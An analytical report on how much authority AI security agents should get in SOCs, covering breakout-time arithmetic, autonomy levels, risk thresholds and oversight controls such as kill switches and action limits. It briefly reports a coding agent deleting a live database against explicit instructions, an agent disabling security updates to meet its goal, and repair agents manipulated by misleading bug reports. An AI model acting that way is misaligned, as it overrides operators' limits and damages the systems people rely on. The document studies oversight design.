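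The NCSC, which has no product to sell, changed its assessment over the autumn. In late September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attacks had not yet risen to match the new AI capabilities. On 24 November the agency published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which describes "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to the agency's account in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, attackers take software that security testers built for trial attacks, most prominently a framework called Artex, and run it on cheap open models. The agency says these frameworks work faster than people and search exhaustively. Martin's report gives no count of the attacks.

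The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) appeared a week later. It followed a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with fairly strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking.

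*NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that the fastest successful attack took 5 hours 18 minutes and that the median cost per success for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The result therefore shows a large gain in skill at low cost, but is weaker evidence about speed. A SOC that took twenty minutes to approve an action could have done so many times during the attack. But the simulated network had no security team, so nobody knows whether the models would have escaped notice or got past a containment action. The NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, and warns against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

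### What a twenty-minute wait costs

Suppose a security operations center requires approval for every containment action, and the manager on call takes 20 minutes to answer. That leaves nine minutes for everything else if the intruder breaks out after 29 minutes, but approval arrives more than 19 minutes too late if the intruder breaks out after 27 seconds.

The SOC also has to detect the intrusion and investigate it, so the time left is:

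time left = breakout time − detection − investigation − approval

CrowdStrike used to recommend detecting an intrusion within one minute and investigating it within ten. The second column of the table uses those targets. The other two columns allow one minute for an agent to investigate, roughly the time TechInformed gives for Google's triage agent. All three leave out the few seconds before the control takes effect.

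| Breakout time | Analyst investigates, 20-minute approval | Agent investigates, 20-minute approval | Agent investigates, no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 minutes (ReliaQuest average) | 3 minutes left | 12 minutes left | 32 minutes left |
| 29 minutes (CrowdStrike average) | 2 minutes late | 7 minutes left | 27 minutes left |
| 4 minutes (ReliaQuest fastest) | 27 minutes late | 18 minutes late | 2 minutes left |
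| 27 seconds (CrowdStrike fastest) | 30 minutes 33 seconds late | 21 minutes 33 seconds late | 1 minute 33 seconds late |

The SOC can meet the deadline against an average intruder and keep its approval step if an agent does the investigating. It could gain more time by paying someone to answer approval requests within two minutes, day and night. The case for removing approval is much stronger against the four-minute intruder, because even a two-minute response would leave no margin.

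An agent that needs a minute to reason is also too slow to stop a 27-second breakout. Even Darktrace's 2017 product, which isolated a computer within thirty seconds, could have acted up to three seconds too late. Very fast breakouts are therefore a better argument for simple detectors that fire immediately, and for limiting in advance what each account can reach, than for an agent that reasons before acting.

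A response that misses the deadline can still be useful, since an intruder on two machines has done less harm than one on fifty. The harm from waiting depends on how fast the attack grows. If the phishing campaign Microsoft described grew exponentially from 10 targets to 3,000, the number of targets doubled about every ten minutes, and a 20-minute wait would have let it nearly quadruple. This is only an illustration, because Microsoft does not describe the pattern of growth, and an attacker may well send most messages in one burst. Many of the targets may also never have clicked on anything.

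Real delays can be much longer than 20 minutes. On 21 September 2026 attackers broke into the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run non-profit, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. Columbus reports that, by the institute's own timings, it took 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it.

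This evidence is useful because it comes from a victim with nothing to sell. Software with authority to disconnect the ticketing server could probably have saved most of a day. The institute was unusual, though, because its response team had to assemble in person and spent much of the delay working out a plan. An agent that drafted the plan and phoned one volunteer for permission might have saved nearly as much time as an agent that acted alone.

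### More alerts than analysts

The argument about volume starts from the alerts that SOCs never investigate. Even at a moderate 500 alerts a day, a team that spent 30 minutes on each, the time TechInformed gives for a review without Google's agent, would need about 31 analysts working eight hours without a break. At the 4,484 alerts a day in the study that Mohsin and colleagues cite, it would need 280. Analysts cope by quickly dismissing most alerts or never opening them, so an intruder can go unnoticed.

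An agent that takes a minute per alert could work through 500 in a little over eight hours, or sooner if several copies ran in parallel. Microsoft's triage agent is meant to handle large numbers of alerts, and it could save a great deal of work if its verdicts are sound.

But the volume of alerts is mainly a reason to let software decide which alerts are real attacks. If one alert in a hundred were real, the team with 500 alerts a day would have about five incidents, and a person could approve the containment actions for those. If an attacker struck many machines at once, however, as Microsoft expects AI-run attacks to do, dozens of requests might arrive within minutes, and the approval queue would grow just when the SOC needed to act quickly.

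### Which steps need to be fast

Speed matters most for containment actions. Once the intruder is confined to one laptop, staff can take an hour to decide whether to wipe it, whose passwords to reset and which customers to inform. Delaying those decisions by 20 minutes rarely does much harm.

Repairs made before an attack, such as those by CrowdStrike's SafeMind, also don't have to be finished within an attacker's breakout time. Attackers exploit new flaws quickly, and the NCSC now asks organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours instead of days, but that still leaves time for a person to review a proposed repair. Kurtz's evidence about speed therefore does not support the "full SOC autonomy" he describes.

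Microsoft's position is more limited. It advertises defence at machine speed, but Perception still requires human approval for high-impact actions (Daws, 2026, *Microsoft Perception coordinates security response agents*). Microsoft's separate attack disruption function contains devices and accounts without waiting for approval. Together, these products fit the evidence on timing fairly well, although "high-impact" is a loose term and suspending the wrong account can also have a high impact.

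### Cyber Shield

The British government wants to apply machine-speed defence to the whole country. The NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out plans for a national Cyber Shield on 7 July 2026. The NCSC's reasoning resembles the vendors'. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* quotes the agency saying that some work by attackers "once took weeks" and now takes minutes, and reports that the agency expects fully autonomous attacks soon.

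Red agents would look for weaknesses and blue agents would defend against attacks, and they might not need a person to step in. Some would work at national level and others under the control of individual organisations, within limits that their owners, government bodies or regulators set. They would also share their findings. If an agent at one water company detected an intruder using a certain web domain, for example, agents at other companies could check for that domain, and an automated process could block it across the country.

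Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists what the NCSC thinks such a system needs. Users must be able to trust the agents to make "safe, reliable and significant real-time changes" and to explain them. The agents need a secure way to cooperate, and the system must scan important British network addresses for exposed weaknesses. The NCSC plans to start with government and critical infrastructure and then move to products that companies can sell more widely. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, acknowledges "significant delivery challenges". His colleague David Chismon has since warned that autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on.

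Practitioners told Computer Weekly that they welcomed the aim but doubted that organisations could carry it out. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio said that old infrastructure and slow patching would keep most of the important organisations from working at machine speed, and that public bodies might struggle to afford AI on this scale. He also worried that poor data and weak control of identities could make the system amplify existing weaknesses. Kevin Marriott of Immersive, a cyber training company, asked what would happen to the findings, since a national scanner could produce a very long list of flaws that nobody has time to fix.

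Adjej's point about infrastructure seems the most serious. An agent can isolate a modern laptop in seconds because the laptop runs software that accepts the command. A twenty-year-old control system at a pumping station may have no such software, and perhaps nobody knows what depends on it. Critical infrastructure, where the NCSC wants to begin, probably has many machines like this.

### Old weaknesses and better basic security

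The main objection to the argument from speed is that basic security should have stopped most of these attacks before speed mattered. The NCSC found that the recent AI-assisted attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that good basic practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Meyers agrees that the agents use known techniques. ReliaQuest's *Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026) traces most of its customers' incidents in 2025 to the same few gaps in basic controls. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse, which tests clients' defences by attacking them, told Computer Weekly that he commonly finds weak passwords, poorly enforced multi-factor authentication and misconfigured systems.

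On this view, an organisation should fix its passwords before it buys an autonomous agent. An intruder who can't log in can't spread through the network, so there is no breakout time to beat. Better passwords also don't carry an agent's risk of isolating a hospital server by mistake.

Pete Luban of AttackIQ, another security company, replied that preventable weaknesses do undermine advanced defences, but that teams "cannot wait until AI-driven attacks are fully mature" to adapt. ReliaQuest's report gives this some support. Five of the gaps it lists also appeared in the previous year's report, so customers had known about them for at least a year, and many had not closed them. The work of closing gaps is also growing. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that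 large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Every customer has to install those fixes, and some updates will break something.

Good security practice does not stop every attack. The intruders at the Dutch institute got in through two zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. AISI's simulated network followed many recommended practices, but two models still broke into it, although a configuration mistake gave them more initial internal access than AISI intended.

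The objection is strongest as advice about what to do first. For most organisations, better passwords and faster patching would probably prevent more harm than an agent with wider authority, and would also reduce alerts. But those fixes can take months or years, and organisations need a way to contain intruders in the meantime. The NCSC describes the current attacks as noisy and easy to detect, so automatic containment may suit them quite well. The NCSC also warns that later attack frameworks may be built for stealth, which would make quick verdicts harder for both software and analysts.

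## The case for granting authority by type of action

Under the middle position, a security product acts alone when a mistake would be small and easy to undo, and a person makes the other decisions. An agent might block a suspicious address at 03:00 without asking anyone, but have to wake the on-call manager before acting on the payments server. Supporters accept that some containment actions cannot wait, but they consider what each action could break as well as how urgent it is.

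*AI SOC Technoscope Series* (2026), by the security market research firm SACR, describes how a single product's authority could vary by action. The product might quarantine malicious emails based on its track record, block known malicious addresses under a written policy, ask before it isolates a computer, and only give advice about administrators' accounts. SACR interviewed 20 security leaders and practitioners and concluded that delays often come from finding out who can authorise an action, since other teams control the accounts and machines, rather than from doubt about the attack. A customer that decides in advance who can authorise each action can respond faster and still have a person make the decision.

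### Five factors for judging an action

Defenders act on live systems, so a mistaken defence can cause the outage it was supposed to prevent. Chismon makes this point in the NCSC post *One does not simply defend agentically*, with examples such as a firewall rule that breaks a business function. According to Martin, the post gives five factors for judging the risk of an automated action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

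Reach is the number of systems and users that one action can affect. If the other four terms have their ordinary meanings, impact is how badly the action affects each system or user, and criticality is how much the organisation depends on them. Predictability is how well staff can foresee the effects, and reversibility is how quickly and completely they can undo them. The table applies these five factors to four actions at an imaginary online retailer.

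| Factor | Block one outside address for an hour | Isolate an employee's laptop | Disable an administrator's account | Shut down the server that takes orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Usually a few users | One person | One person, plus any program that uses the account | Every customer |
| Impact | One site or service is out of reach | Most work stops | Repairs and scheduled jobs may stop | Sales stop |
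| Criticality | Usually low | Depends on the employee | High, especially during an attack | High |
| Predictability | Good, unless many services share the address | Good | Poor if nobody knows which programs use the account | Poor if other systems depend on the server |
| Reversibility | Ends by itself | Usually one command | Quick for the account, slower for failed jobs | A restart may take hours and lose unfinished orders |
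| Suitable authority | Act alone | Act alone on ordinary laptops | Ask first | Ask first |

The target of an action can matter as much as its type. Even a seemingly harmless action, such as blocking an address, can disrupt the retailer's payment service if the address belongs to a cloud provider that also hosts that service. A rule that lets an agent block addresses therefore needs a list of addresses the agent must not block.

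The NCSC would start more cautiously than the approach in the table. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) summarises the agency's advice that automation can safely begin where the tool advises a person, works on a limited set of systems, and makes changes that staff could easily undo. Martin gives Chismon's example of AI that summarises intelligence about attackers for analysts. Chismon also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy. The NCSC's factors support the method of the middle position, but the agency has not endorsed letting agents act alone today, even on small matters.

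### A highest level for each action

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses similar factors to set the highest level of autonomy that each action may have. Ghanem, a researcher at Keele University and the University of Liverpool, offers the framework as an argument and reports no new experiment. It has five criteria:

- Consequence is the harm a wrong action would do, which roughly combines the NCSC's reach, impact and criticality.
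- Reversibility is whether staff can undo the action, and how fast. Ghanem considers it the most important criterion.
- Time-criticality compares the time available with the time a competent person would need to review the action.
- Verifiability is whether something independent of the acting model can check its judgement. Ghanem prefers software with fixed rules to a second AI model.
- Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker can influence the information behind the action, or whether the action changes the defences themselves.

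| Highest level | Who acts | When Ghanem allows it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: manual | A person, perhaps with information from software | Always | |
| 1: advisory | A person, after a proposal from software | No independent check exists, and the consequences are serious or an attacker could shape the evidence | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |
| 2: approved | Software, after a person approves each action | The action is serious or hard to undo, and there is time for review | Isolating a production system that has no automatic restoration |
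| 3: bounded | Software, within limits a person set earlier | The action is reversible or checkable and too urgent for review, or it misses only one condition for level 4 | Blocking an address, with automatic expiry |
| 4: full | Software, with people informed afterwards or not at all | Undoing is fast and automatic, consequences are low, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence | Removing duplicate alerts and ranking the rest |

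Some decisions always stay with people, including retraining a detection model, switching off a control and changing the agent's limits.

Ghanem uses the same level numbers as Mohsin and colleagues but defines the levels differently. At level 2, Ghanem requires a person to approve every action, while Mohsin and colleagues require approval only for critical ones. Ghanem argues that most disputes about human oversight are really about whether people mean level 2 or level 3.

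The framework also separates three human roles. An operator, such as the analyst on call, approves or performs individual actions. A supervisor adjusts the limits, watches the agent work and can stop it. An accountable owner decides which actions may reach levels 3 and 4, accepts the remaining risk, and is responsible for the outcome at every level. Ghanem wants this owner to be independent of the team that runs the models. An operator who lacks the time, skill or information to judge a request does not count as oversight.

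For urgent actions, the accountable owner approves in advance an "action envelope", a set of permitted actions with limits on their use. The agent can then act within the envelope without delay, and people audit a sample of its actions afterwards. Any action outside the envelope needs approval first, even if it is urgent. An accepted risk of this framework is that some attacks will succeed because the only fast response was too dangerous to automate.

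Two of Ghanem's assignments are questionable. The definition of level 3 covers only reversible actions, but its conditions also allow an irreversible action if it is urgent and checkable, which could include wiping a laptop that holds a known malicious file. A customer would do better to follow the stricter definition. Ghanem puts alert ranking at level 4 because it changes nothing on the network, but attackers can influence the ranking through the file names and commands they choose, which appear in alerts. An analyst may never see an alert at the bottom of the list. Level 3, with people checking a sample of low-ranked alerts, seems safer.

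Supporters of the middle position also disagree about isolating a computer. Ghanem would let software isolate even a production machine without approval, provided the customer has tested automatic restoration. SACR would usually require approval at first, even for ordinary computers. They disagree partly about how reversible isolation is, which each customer can test on its own network. If staff isolate twenty of their own laptops, isolation is reversible there if all twenty return within a minute, and much less so if three need a technician to visit.

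### When acting is worth the risk

A simple calculation gives the minimum probability of a real attack at which an agent should act. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected attack is real, *L* the loss that acting would prevent if it is, and *D* the loss from disruption if it is not. *L* is net of any disruption that the action causes during a real attack.

If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*D*, because acting is a mistake only when there is no attack. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *pL*. Acting is cheaper when

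(1 − *p*)*D* < *pL*, which rearranges to *p* > *D*/(*D* + *L*).

Two invented cases give different thresholds. Isolating a laptop by mistake costs $2,000 in lost work, and isolating it during a real attack averts a loss of $200,000, so the threshold is 2,000/202,000, or about 1%. Shutting down the retailer's order server by mistake costs $500,000, and shutting it down during a real attack averts a loss of $1,000,000, so the threshold is 500,000/1,500,000, or about 33%.

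Both thresholds are below 50%, so it can make sense to act against something that is probably harmless. At a probability of 2%, the agent would isolate 49 innocent laptops for each compromised one. The mistakes would cost $98,000, and the one correct action would save $200,000. Employees would notice only the 49 mistaken isolations, and might press the company to switch the product off. An accurate estimate of *D* has to include that loss of goodwill.

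#### What the rule assumes

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that when an agent gives alerts a 40% chance of being real, about 40% of them should be real. Whether current agents achieve this is uncertain. Suppose the agent estimates 40% when the true probability is 10%. The error wouldn't change the decision about the laptop, because both figures are far above 1%. For the server, the agent would shut down sales at an expected cost of $450,000 to avoid an expected loss of $100,000. Poor estimates therefore matter much less for cheap, reversible actions than for expensive ones, which is a strong argument for treating them differently.

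An agent may rely on a second check to confirm its verdict, so it also matters whether the two checks make errors independently. Suppose one alert in a hundred is a real attack, and two models each flag every real attack and 10% of harmless alerts. If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly flag 1% of harmless alerts, and an alert that both flag has about a 50% chance of being real. If they make the same mistakes, the chance is only about 9%. The agent would shut down the order server only if it assumed the mistakes were independent.

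Ghanem measures this problem by dividing the rate at which two systems fail together by the rate expected if their failures were independent. The ratio is 1 for independent systems and 10 for the two models that make identical mistakes. Ghanem cites a 2026 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, in which a majority vote among five AI-written programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. The experiment tested code, so the effect could be larger or smaller for security verdicts. But the result still gives customers good reason to distrust a product that checks one model's work with a similar model.

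The rule's most serious omission is the option to ask a person or investigate further. If each alert in the SOC with 500 alerts a day, five of them real, concerned a different laptop, each would have a 1% chance of being real before any investigation. That is just above the laptop threshold of 0.99%, so under the rule the SOC would isolate all 500 laptops, spending $990,000 on needless isolations to save $1,000,000. Investigating each alert for a minute first would be better.

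Asking has a cost too, because the attack continues during the wait. If a share *w* of the loss happens before the person answers, the expected cost of asking is *pwL*, leaving aside the person's time. The agent should then act without asking only when

*p* > *D*/(*D* + *wL*).

| | Isolate the laptop | Shut down the order server |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold if the only alternative is to do nothing | 1% | 33% |
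| Threshold if asking is possible and the wait costs a fifth of the loss | 5% | 71% |
| Threshold if asking is possible and the wait costs a fiftieth of the loss | 33% | 96% |

At a probability of 60%, the agent should isolate the laptop immediately in all three rows, but it should ask before isolating the server whenever someone is available to answer. The table also shows that staffing affects how much authority an agent needs, since a company that answers requests quickly loses less by requiring approval. But the calculation overstates the value of human approval because it assumes that the person always gives the right answer.

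#### Scoring without money

Few companies could put reliable dollar figures on *D* and *L*. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) avoids them in GuardedAct, a system that repairs failures in computer services and does not deal with attacks. GuardedAct gives each action a score:

score = 1 − (*B*/*B*max)(1 − *r*)

Here *B* is the action's reach, *B*max is the largest reach of any action being considered in the incident, and *r* is how easily staff can reverse that type of action, from 0 to 1. The researchers set *r* using 30 recovery records they had labelled by hand. Undoing a configuration change has an *r* of 0.90, and restarting a service has an *r* of 0.10. The system acts alone if the score is at least 0.6 and otherwise sends the action to a person.

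A restart can therefore run automatically only if its reach is less than about 44% of the largest candidate's, so the result depends on the alternatives. A restart that affects 40 machines would pass if another candidate affected 100, but a restart of one minor machine would fail if it were the only candidate. A SOC that used the formula should measure reach against a fixed limit instead. It would also need to test the verdict separately, because the score measures only what the action could break.

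### Oversight arrangements

A customer can put these ideas into practice with several controls, each of which limits a different kind of mistake.

The customer first needs to set permissions for each action. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes a table with one row for each security task. Each row records how independently the AI may act, who answers for it, where a person can approve or reverse an action, what harm remains possible, and what would prompt a review of the decision. In a summary for SANS, a security training organisation, Zeltser separates reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. An agent that handles phishing could read every mailbox on its own but need approval for each deletion. Many organisations lack even an informal record of this kind. In a 2026 SANS survey that Zeltser cites, 41% of respondents used generative AI for security under strict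 policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy.

Permissions work best when the software enforces them. Ghanem describes a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The vendor responded by separating test data from live data and adding a mode in which the agent could only plan. A security agent whose account has no right to delete mailboxes can't delete them, even if it misreads its instructions. D3 Security's *Security Operations Glossary* describes a related control in the company's own product, which tags each command by risk and uses the tag to decide whether a person must approve it.

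Some assets, such as the machines that run a hospital ward, need an exemption from automatic action. If the organisation lists the exempt assets, the agent can act on a new server until someone remembers to add it. A list of the assets on which the agent may act is safer, because a forgotten server stays under human control. With either list, automatic containment will not stop an intruder on an exempt machine, so these machines need someone who can respond quickly.

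A confidence threshold lets the agent act only when its estimate is high enough. As the laptop and the server show, one threshold does not suit every action. Under the simple rule, requiring 99% confidence makes sense only if a mistake would do 99 times as much harm as a correct action would prevent. That ratio might be right for a power station's control system, but applying the same threshold to laptops would leave many compromised ones online. If the agent cannot reach a device's records, it should pass the case to a person, because finding no sign of an intruder means little when it has not been able to look.

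An expiry time on containment actions limits how long a mistake can last. If an agent wrongly blocks a supplier's address at 18:00 on Friday, a four-hour limit restores the connection that night, while a permanent block might last until Monday. The limit has to give staff time to investigate, or an intruder can wait for the block to expire. An agent could renew the block while the evidence persists, but repeated renewals amount to a permanent block, so any renewal after the first or second should require a person's approval.

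Rollback returns a system to its earlier state, and customers can often set up their systems to allow it. Zeltser suggests quarantining suspicious emails instead of deleting them. Because an administrator can then restore a legitimate message, it is reasonable to let the agent remove emails without approval. The reversal script that Vallabhaneni and colleagues require goes into the incident ticket, where an analyst can run it with one click. Staff still have to test that reversal works. SACR warns that a success message from another system doesn't prove that the intended change happened, and this also applies when the change is a rollback. Rollback also can't recover the sales a shop lost while its server was offline.

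A limit on actions per hour catches an agent that keeps repeating a mistake. The NCSC and its partner agencies abroad warn that problems can be harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. A SOC that normally isolates three laptops a day might let its agent isolate ten in an hour before it has to call a person. Isolating ten servers could do far more damage than isolating ten laptops, so the limit should count the users affected as well as the number of commands.

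The customer also needs a way to stop the agent. The NCSC advises organisations to keep an emergency shutdown for AI agents, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. Ghanem argues that the switch must work from outside the AI system, because an attacker who has corrupted the model may have corrupted every check that depends on it. Simple software with fixed limits could trigger the shutdown, though a person would still have to set the limits. Ghanem also recommends timing the shutdown in drills. Stopping the agent prevents new actions but does not reconnect machines it has already isolated, so staff also need a way to reverse its recent actions from an account it does not control.

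Finally, a customer can extend authority in stages, of which SACR describes four. The product first only recommends actions, then prepares them for approval, and later acts alone within a written policy. In the last stage, it keeps that authority for a particular action because its record has stayed within agreed limits. A failure can return it to an earlier stage. Zeltser would also give every grant of authority an end date and reopen the decision after a significant change to the model, because the agent earned its authority under the old version. *Trust, Then Autonomy* (2026), a conference talk, likewise argues that customers grant autonomy based on evidence over time and that vendors cannot grant it for them.

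Staged extension works much better for common actions than for rare ones. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, a SOC needs about 300 consecutive actions without a mistake. An agent that quarantines 50 emails a day could reach that in a week, but one that proposes five server shutdowns a year would need 60 years. Its model would change many times before then. Simulations and exercises can add evidence, but a customer may never have a good statistical case for automating its most dangerous actions. SACR accepts that some of them may always need approval.

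Buyers may struggle to find all these controls in one product. The second part of SACR's *AI SOC Technoscope Series* (2026) compares 18 products and finds that investigating and summarising alerts have become common. Products differ far more in how they control an action, carry it out and verify the result.

### When small actions add up

The main weakness of judging actions one at a time is that many small actions can together have a large effect. Suppose a faulty software update makes 600 laptops behave as if they had been compromised. An agent with permission to isolate any ordinary laptop isolates all of them. Each action is within its authority, but together they close the company's offices, which no one would have given the agent permission to do in a single command.

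The harm can also grow faster than the number of mistakes. If the help desk can check and release 20 laptops an hour, employees with ten isolated laptops lose fewer than three working hours in total. With 600 isolated laptops, the last employee waits 30 hours and the company loses about 9,000 hours, more than 3,000 times as many for 60 times the laptops. The $2,000 estimate for one laptop is therefore far too low for the six-hundredth.

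Supporters of the middle position can reply that limits should apply to the agent's total number of actions as well as to each action. With a limit of ten isolations an hour, the agent would take ten laptops offline before a person looked at the faulty update. That person's decision would also be easier than usual, because a single judgment about the update would settle all 600 cases. A tested command to release every affected laptop at once would reduce the damage further.

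The reply is convincing for repeated mistakes, but if real ransomware struck 600 laptops at once, the limit would stop the agent after the tenth, when speed mattered most. The company could let the agent continue on each machine where a fixed check, such as a match with a known ransomware file, confirms the attack. It could also keep someone on call who can lift the limit within two minutes.

Limits on each type of action are less effective against harmful combinations. An agent might disable one payroll clerk's account, isolate the other clerk's laptop and block the bank's address on the day salaries are due. Each action would be well within its hourly limit. To catch the combination, the software would need data showing that all three actions affect payroll, and many organisations have no reliable record of which people, machines and connections each service depends on.

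## The case for keeping a person answerable for each action

A payroll manager would know that the three actions in the payday example would together stop everyone's salary. The most cautious position relies on this kind of knowledge. Its supporters would let AI gather evidence and draft a plan, but they want a person to consider each containment action before it happens and answer for the result.

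Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues for this in the NCSC post that sets out the five factors. He starts from a maxim by the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. As Martin reports it, the argument has three steps:

1. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malicious software contacts its owner. A defender's tool often gets no such signal.
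2. A failed attack may simply achieve nothing. A failed defensive action can disrupt the live system that the defender wanted to protect.
3. A person must therefore weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

Heaton lists the agency's examples of political problems, such as finding the money to replace an ageing server, or getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is certain what it might break. A more capable agent would not solve either problem. But an organisation can settle some political questions in advance. If the sales director agrees in January that the SOC may isolate any sales laptop, nobody has to argue about it at 03:00 in June. The maxim therefore supports deciding before an attack who has authority at least as well as it supports deciding on each action separately.

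### Signals of success

Some defensive actions do produce a clear signal, but it usually answers only part of what the defender needs to know.

| Action | What software can check at once | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a flaw | The original exploit now fails | Whether another program relied on the old behaviour |
| Isolate a laptop | The laptop is offline | Whether an intruder was using it |
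| Reset a stolen password | The old password fails | Whether the intruder created a second account |
| Restore files from a backup | The files match the backup | Whether the intruder had already altered the backup |

Patching comes closest to the attacker's position. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the original exploit must fail against the repaired program. The test exposed major weaknesses in AI models that had done well on shallower measures. In another benchmark, even the best repair agents had low success rates when a patch had to stop the attack and keep the program working. Other researchers wrote misleading bug reports that tricked repair agents into writing patches that passed the program's ordinary tests but added serious flaws. Software can therefore check a patch automatically, but only with good tests, which someone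 has to write.

The signals an attacker receives can also mislead. The AI agent that completed a whole attack on Amazon's decoy in under thirteen minutes presumably got every sign of success, but it had stolen nothing of value. An intruder gets no reliable signal about whether the defenders have noticed.

Shahriar and colleagues found that research on both attack and defence clusters around tasks with immediate feedback. They counted 52 papers on agents that discover flaws and 50 on agents that exploit them, but only two on staying in a network unnoticed and three on getting data out. For defence, they counted 27 papers on detection, 19 on repair and six on response. Ethical concerns probably also discourage work on stealthy malicious software. Still, the counts suggest that the difference in Chismon's first step is more between tasks than between attackers and defenders. The step still applies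 to containment, the task that matters most here, because containment provides poor feedback.

### The cost of failure

Bianco, in *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, an article for the security vendor Splunk, disputes the common view that attackers have the easier job. An intruder who gets in still has to explore the network, set up lasting access and reach other machines without setting off an alert. The defender needs to catch only one of these steps to stop the whole operation.

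How much this matters depends on the attacker. A spy who needs one ministry's files may lose months of work, while a criminal can try another company. AI has made each attempt cheap. Shahriar and colleagues cite an agent that exploited 87% of a set of recently published flaws at about $8.80 each. For such criminals, Chismon's second step seems right.

The case for keeping a person answerable also holds for many defensive actions. Chismon gives the example of a patch that takes down the VPN, the connection that staff use to work remotely. Martin also reports Chismon's joke that, to some board members, a defensive mistake that shuts down the company's IT would look much like an attack, except that they can phone the defender and shout. Unlike an attacker, the defender has to explain a mistake to colleagues.

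The second step is weaker for small actions, because blocking one outside address for an hour rarely does much damage, even when the block is a mistake. It also covers only the mistakes that come from acting. An agent that wrongly judges a real intrusion harmless leaves the same live system exposed.

### Weighing an action and answering for it

Taken literally, the conclusion covers too many actions. If a company's email filter stopped 40,000 messages a day, having a person spend ten seconds on each would take 111 hours a day, or about 14 full-time staff. Chismon surely doesn't want this. He advises organisations to start with low-risk uses of AI, and his five factors for judging risk would be of little use if every action needed the same scrutiny.

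A more reasonable version of this case would require a person's approval for any action that could do serious harm, until someone shows that the software can take it safely alone. Supporters of granting authority by type of action might accept much of this, but they would disagree about how much evidence is enough and what to do until someone has it. Martin reports that the NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on AI for cyber defence, which is meant to help find ways to make autonomous actions safe.

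Accountability alone doesn't require a person to approve each action. A head of security can answer for 40,000 blocked emails without reading any of them, because they chose the filter, set its limits and deal with complaints. The argument for requiring approval therefore also depends on the premise that a person who looked at each case would decide better than the software.

The lack of a clear success signal does not establish that premise, because a manager who approves a firewall rule gets no better signal than an agent does and has fewer chances to learn from the result. But the manager may know things that no log contains, such as that salaries go out today. That is a good reason to ask people about actions whose effects depend on such knowledge, though they also have to notice the problem in the time available.

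### The Five Eyes guidance

Six government agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) have also advised caution in joint guidance, which CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber security agency, announced on 1 May. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), covers AI agents in general, including ones that buy supplies or answer customers, rather than security products in particular. It describes five categories of risk.

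| Category | What can go wrong | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An intruder compromises a minor tool that a purchasing agent relies on, then approves payments with the agent's rights |
| Design and configuration | The setup leaves gaps | A support agent keeps relying on permissions that the system checked only at start-up |
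| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | An agent that must keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents | One agent invents an output and the next accepts it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Several agents handle a payment, and nobody can tell which one caused the mistake |

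Security agents can have all of these problems. The privilege risk is especially hard to avoid, because an agent that can disable any account in the company needs powerful rights. An intruder who took control of the agent would have those rights too.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to critical systems. People should approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions count as high-impact. A person should also review any request to delete logs. This makes particular sense in a SOC because intruders often want to destroy evidence of what they did. Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

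The low-risk rule would forbid most current security agents if a SOC applied it strictly. Even an agent that only investigates alerts reads sensitive data, and containment often affects critical systems. The agencies probably don't intend this, since they also describe how to control high-stakes actions by requiring several agents to agree and a person to approve them.

The guidance's preference for resilience over efficiency is also harder to apply to security than to other work. A purchasing agent that has to wait for approval sends an invoice late, but while a security agent waits, ransomware may reach more machines, so the delay can reduce resilience as well as efficiency. The guidance is persuasive about reversibility and limiting an agent's rights, but it doesn't settle whether to require approval when an attack is spreading.

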